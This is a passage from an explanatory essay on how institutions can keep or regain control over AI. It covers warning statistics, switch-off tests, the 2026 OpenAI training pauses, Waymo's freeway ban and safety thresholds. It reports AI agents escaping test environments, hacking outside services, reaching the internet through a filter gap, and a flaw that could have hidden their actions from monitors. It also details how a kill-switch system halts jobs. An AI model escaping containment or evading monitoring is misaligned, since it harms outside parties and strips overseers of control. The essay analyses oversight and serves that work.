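One experiment used such a warning to prevent a harmful change. For *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), Pace, Batt and colleagues gradually added nutrients to two lakes and left a third alone. They stopped adding nutrients to one lake when its warning signs crossed limits they had set in advance. Its algae soon fell to about the level in the untouched lake, while the lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom.

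### Late warnings and false alarms

Few institutions could measure as often as the lake experiment, in which automatic sensors tested the water throughout the day. An office might have one figure a month. Short records understate high correlations, so two years of monthly figures would on average give correlations of about 0.5 and 0.75 in the two cases above. Either estimate could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so the office could miss a real change or see one that hadn't happened. Monthly figures would also have given only six or seven data points for the half-year in which Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

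A sudden shock may also give no warning. If a budget cut removes half the officials in one day, checking can collapse even if it had been recovering quickly from disruptions until then. There may also be no warning if there is no stable habit to recover to. The official in Huang and Vishnoi's model starts on the wrong side of a boundary and slides steadily towards full reliance on AI, so her skill and delegation never fluctuate around a normal level.

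People could easily lose control gradually, without reaching a tipping point. Officials might spend 20 minutes on each draft this year, 18 next year and 16 the year after, and always return quickly to their usual review time after a busy month. Critical slowing down would never appear, but in ten years they would be signing drafts they hadn't read.

False alarms can occur when larger shocks raise the variance even though recovery is as fast as ever, or when a steady trend in the figures makes one month resemble the next. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The collapsed systems showed the supposed warning signs unusually often. Researchers who look for such signs only in past collapses can therefore overestimate how well the signs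 work.

Human institutions may also behave differently from lakes. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) studied American and European share prices in *Lack of critical slowing down suggests that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions*. Prices became more variable before major crashes but did not show the rise in correlation that the theory predicts. These statistics are easy to compute and probably most useful as a reason to investigate further, since the absence of a warning would give an institution little reason to feel safe.

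### Switching the system off

An organisation can directly test its ability to recover by switching the AI off for a while and trying to carry on without it. RAND's researchers recommend checking whether people could restore human decision-making, and a switch-off test is the most convincing way to check. It measures how much work people can still do, how well they do it, what it costs and how many skilled staff it takes. The test works whether or not a tipping point exists.

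Suppose the tax office settles 1,000 disputes a week, and a trained official can settle ten a week without AI. The office would need 100 such officials to keep up without AI, but a test finds only six. Those six could settle 60 disputes a week, or 6% of the normal number.

The result also gives a rough recovery time. If each trained official can teach two recruits a year, and those recruits can then teach others, six officials become 18 after one year, 54 after two and 162 after three. The office could work without AI again during the third year. If it had only two trained officials, it would need until the fourth year. If it had none, it couldn't train anyone without outside help. The estimated recovery time grows slowly as officials retire, then jumps when the last one leaves. The office should therefore act on a long recovery time well before then.

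Some industries already practise working without the systems they normally rely on. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Hospitals keep paper forms and rehearse using them in case their computers fail. North American grid operators must plan and rehearse how they would restart the grid after a blackout.

Attacks have tested some of these fallbacks. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The electricity companies restored it within hours because crews could go to the substations and work the equipment by hand, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016). When criminals attacked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, the service shut down all its IT systems. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and kept treating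 patients, but cancelled many appointments. Full recovery took about four months, as PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes.

These fallbacks mostly replace records and switches, so doctors still knew how to diagnose patients without a computer. If AI made the diagnoses, a test would also have to check whether doctors could still make them without it. Pilots who practise steering by hand may still struggle to work out where they are, as the 747 study found.

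A badly designed test could also give false reassurance. An office with a week's notice could call back retired officials, and any office could get through a single day by postponing difficult cases. An office could also pass by borrowing staff from a neighbouring town, but that wouldn't work if every town lost the same AI system at once. A better test would be unannounced, last several weeks and use a random tenth of the cases, with outside experts judging the rulings. Some taxpayers would wait longer for refunds, which is one reason few managers would volunteer.

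An institution can also keep some control without going back to human work. Sienicki and Sienicki list the ability to replace a system as one of the things that can keep delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment. If the tax office could switch to a competitor's AI within a week, it would have some power over its supplier even if no official could write a ruling. But switching helps less if both systems learned from the same old rulings and treat carers the same way.

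### The withdrawals of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models, and California restricted the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. These cases show that people could still stop some advanced AI, but they are weaker evidence that people could live without it.

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. The company wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

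OpenAI could accept the pause partly because most of its business continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and customer products were not interrupted. The pause delayed future models, but people could still use the models they already relied on.

The second pause began after an agent in a training run reached the internet on 20 September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how the agent used a gap in the network filters to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

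A month earlier, OpenAI had set out a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a most serious level alert about it is false. If this rule applied to the September alert, the run went on for about five times as long as it should have. Detection took minutes, so the delay came from the response.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a sensible way to find flaws, but the pause wasn't a switch-off test, because OpenAI used AI to help decide when it could safely resume. It also expects models to do most of its security work soon.

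Reuters also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. An alarm that worked in September might therefore have missed an agent that was trying to avoid it.

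By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

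The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. The two and a half hours in September also included any time staff spent investigating and deciding. If staff took just as long to decide again, a faster switch would make little difference. The faster switch helps most when the monitoring system can stop a job by itself, which it failed to do in September.

Control Room is also designed to fail safely. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. This suits research, because an interrupted experiment mostly harms the company running it. A hospital whose staff could no longer calculate doses on their own couldn't use such a system, because refusing requests would endanger patients. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services.

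Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying passengers on freeways when California barred them from those roads on 11 November. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody had crashed or been hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported later that month that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

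California could stop the freeway rides with little disruption because passengers could take a slower route through the city, hire a human driver or drive themselves. The state had about 27 million licensed drivers, and its roads, courts and police didn't rely on Waymo. The same order would be much harder to give in 2050 if most Californians under 40 had never learned to drive and the bus companies had closed. The regulator would still have the legal power to stop the rides, but using it would leave millions of people stranded.

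Even in 2026, the ban may have done harm that was hard to see. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. If that advantage also holds on freeways, some passengers who switched to human drivers were in more danger. A government that withdraws a good AI system may therefore have to accept harm to keep control, and voters will notice the harm more easily.

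None of these withdrawals tested the fifth link, because nobody had to take back work they had forgotten how to do. Each was also a response to a visible failure, either a break-in or cars driving where they shouldn't.

### Deciding to act on a warning

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews the evidence on whether a model is safe enough to release and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Those leaders, who are also responsible for the company's growth, make the final decision. In the United States, politicians disagree about who else should be able to stop a model. Stan describes one bill that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, and another that would leave that power with the companies. California's governor has ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for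 the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

A government can be reluctant to use such power. After agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

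Companies face the same pressure from each other. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have been right, but a company with a competitor close behind would have a reason to reach that conclusion whether or not it was true. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a rival that skipped it could do about a fifth more work with the same computers.

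In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Agreement might be difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

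Agreeing on thresholds beforehand should make it easier to act, because people can set them before they know who will lose money. OpenAI's thresholds have a mixed record. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes an early version of the company's safety policy that barred it from further developing a model that crossed the "Critical" threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach that level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. By then, reaching the threshold led to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model.

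The change may be smaller than it looks, because the early rule judged a model's risk after safeguards, and good enough safeguards could have kept Astra below the limit. The threshold also had real effects. Once OpenAI suspected in August that Astra might cross it, the company required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and much of the work on Astra stayed paused until it met stricter security standards. But OpenAI was rewriting the policy at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its limits didn't firmly bind it, because it could revise them as it approached them.

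Since April 2025, the policy has also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions make it harder to weaken the requirements quietly, but the exception means one careless company can still weaken another's limits.

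Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, explain why such limits tend to erode. In their model, an organisation tries to minimise the combined cost of human review, AI work and delay. This sum leaves out the value of being able to return to human work, so spending to preserve that ability looks like waste. They propose that AI should never have authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse. They offer a proof that people stay in charge if this and two other limits hold, but it can't show that organisations under pressure would keep those limits.

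Another approach is to require new evidence before AI training or use can continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it. Under a similar rule, the tax office's permission to use AI would expire each year unless the office had passed a switch-off test. Under most current arrangements, AI use continues unless someone acts to stop it.

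Parliament would still face pressure to renew the permission after a failed test, because refusing would delay everyone's refunds. It could reduce that pressure by requiring the tax office to pay part of its savings from AI into a fund for training officials. Owners of American nuclear power plants similarly have to set aside money for dismantling them while the plants still earn revenue. An independent inspector could start spending the fund as soon as the office could handle less than, say, 30% of its disputes by hand, without waiting for parliament to find the money or for taxpayers to notice a problem.
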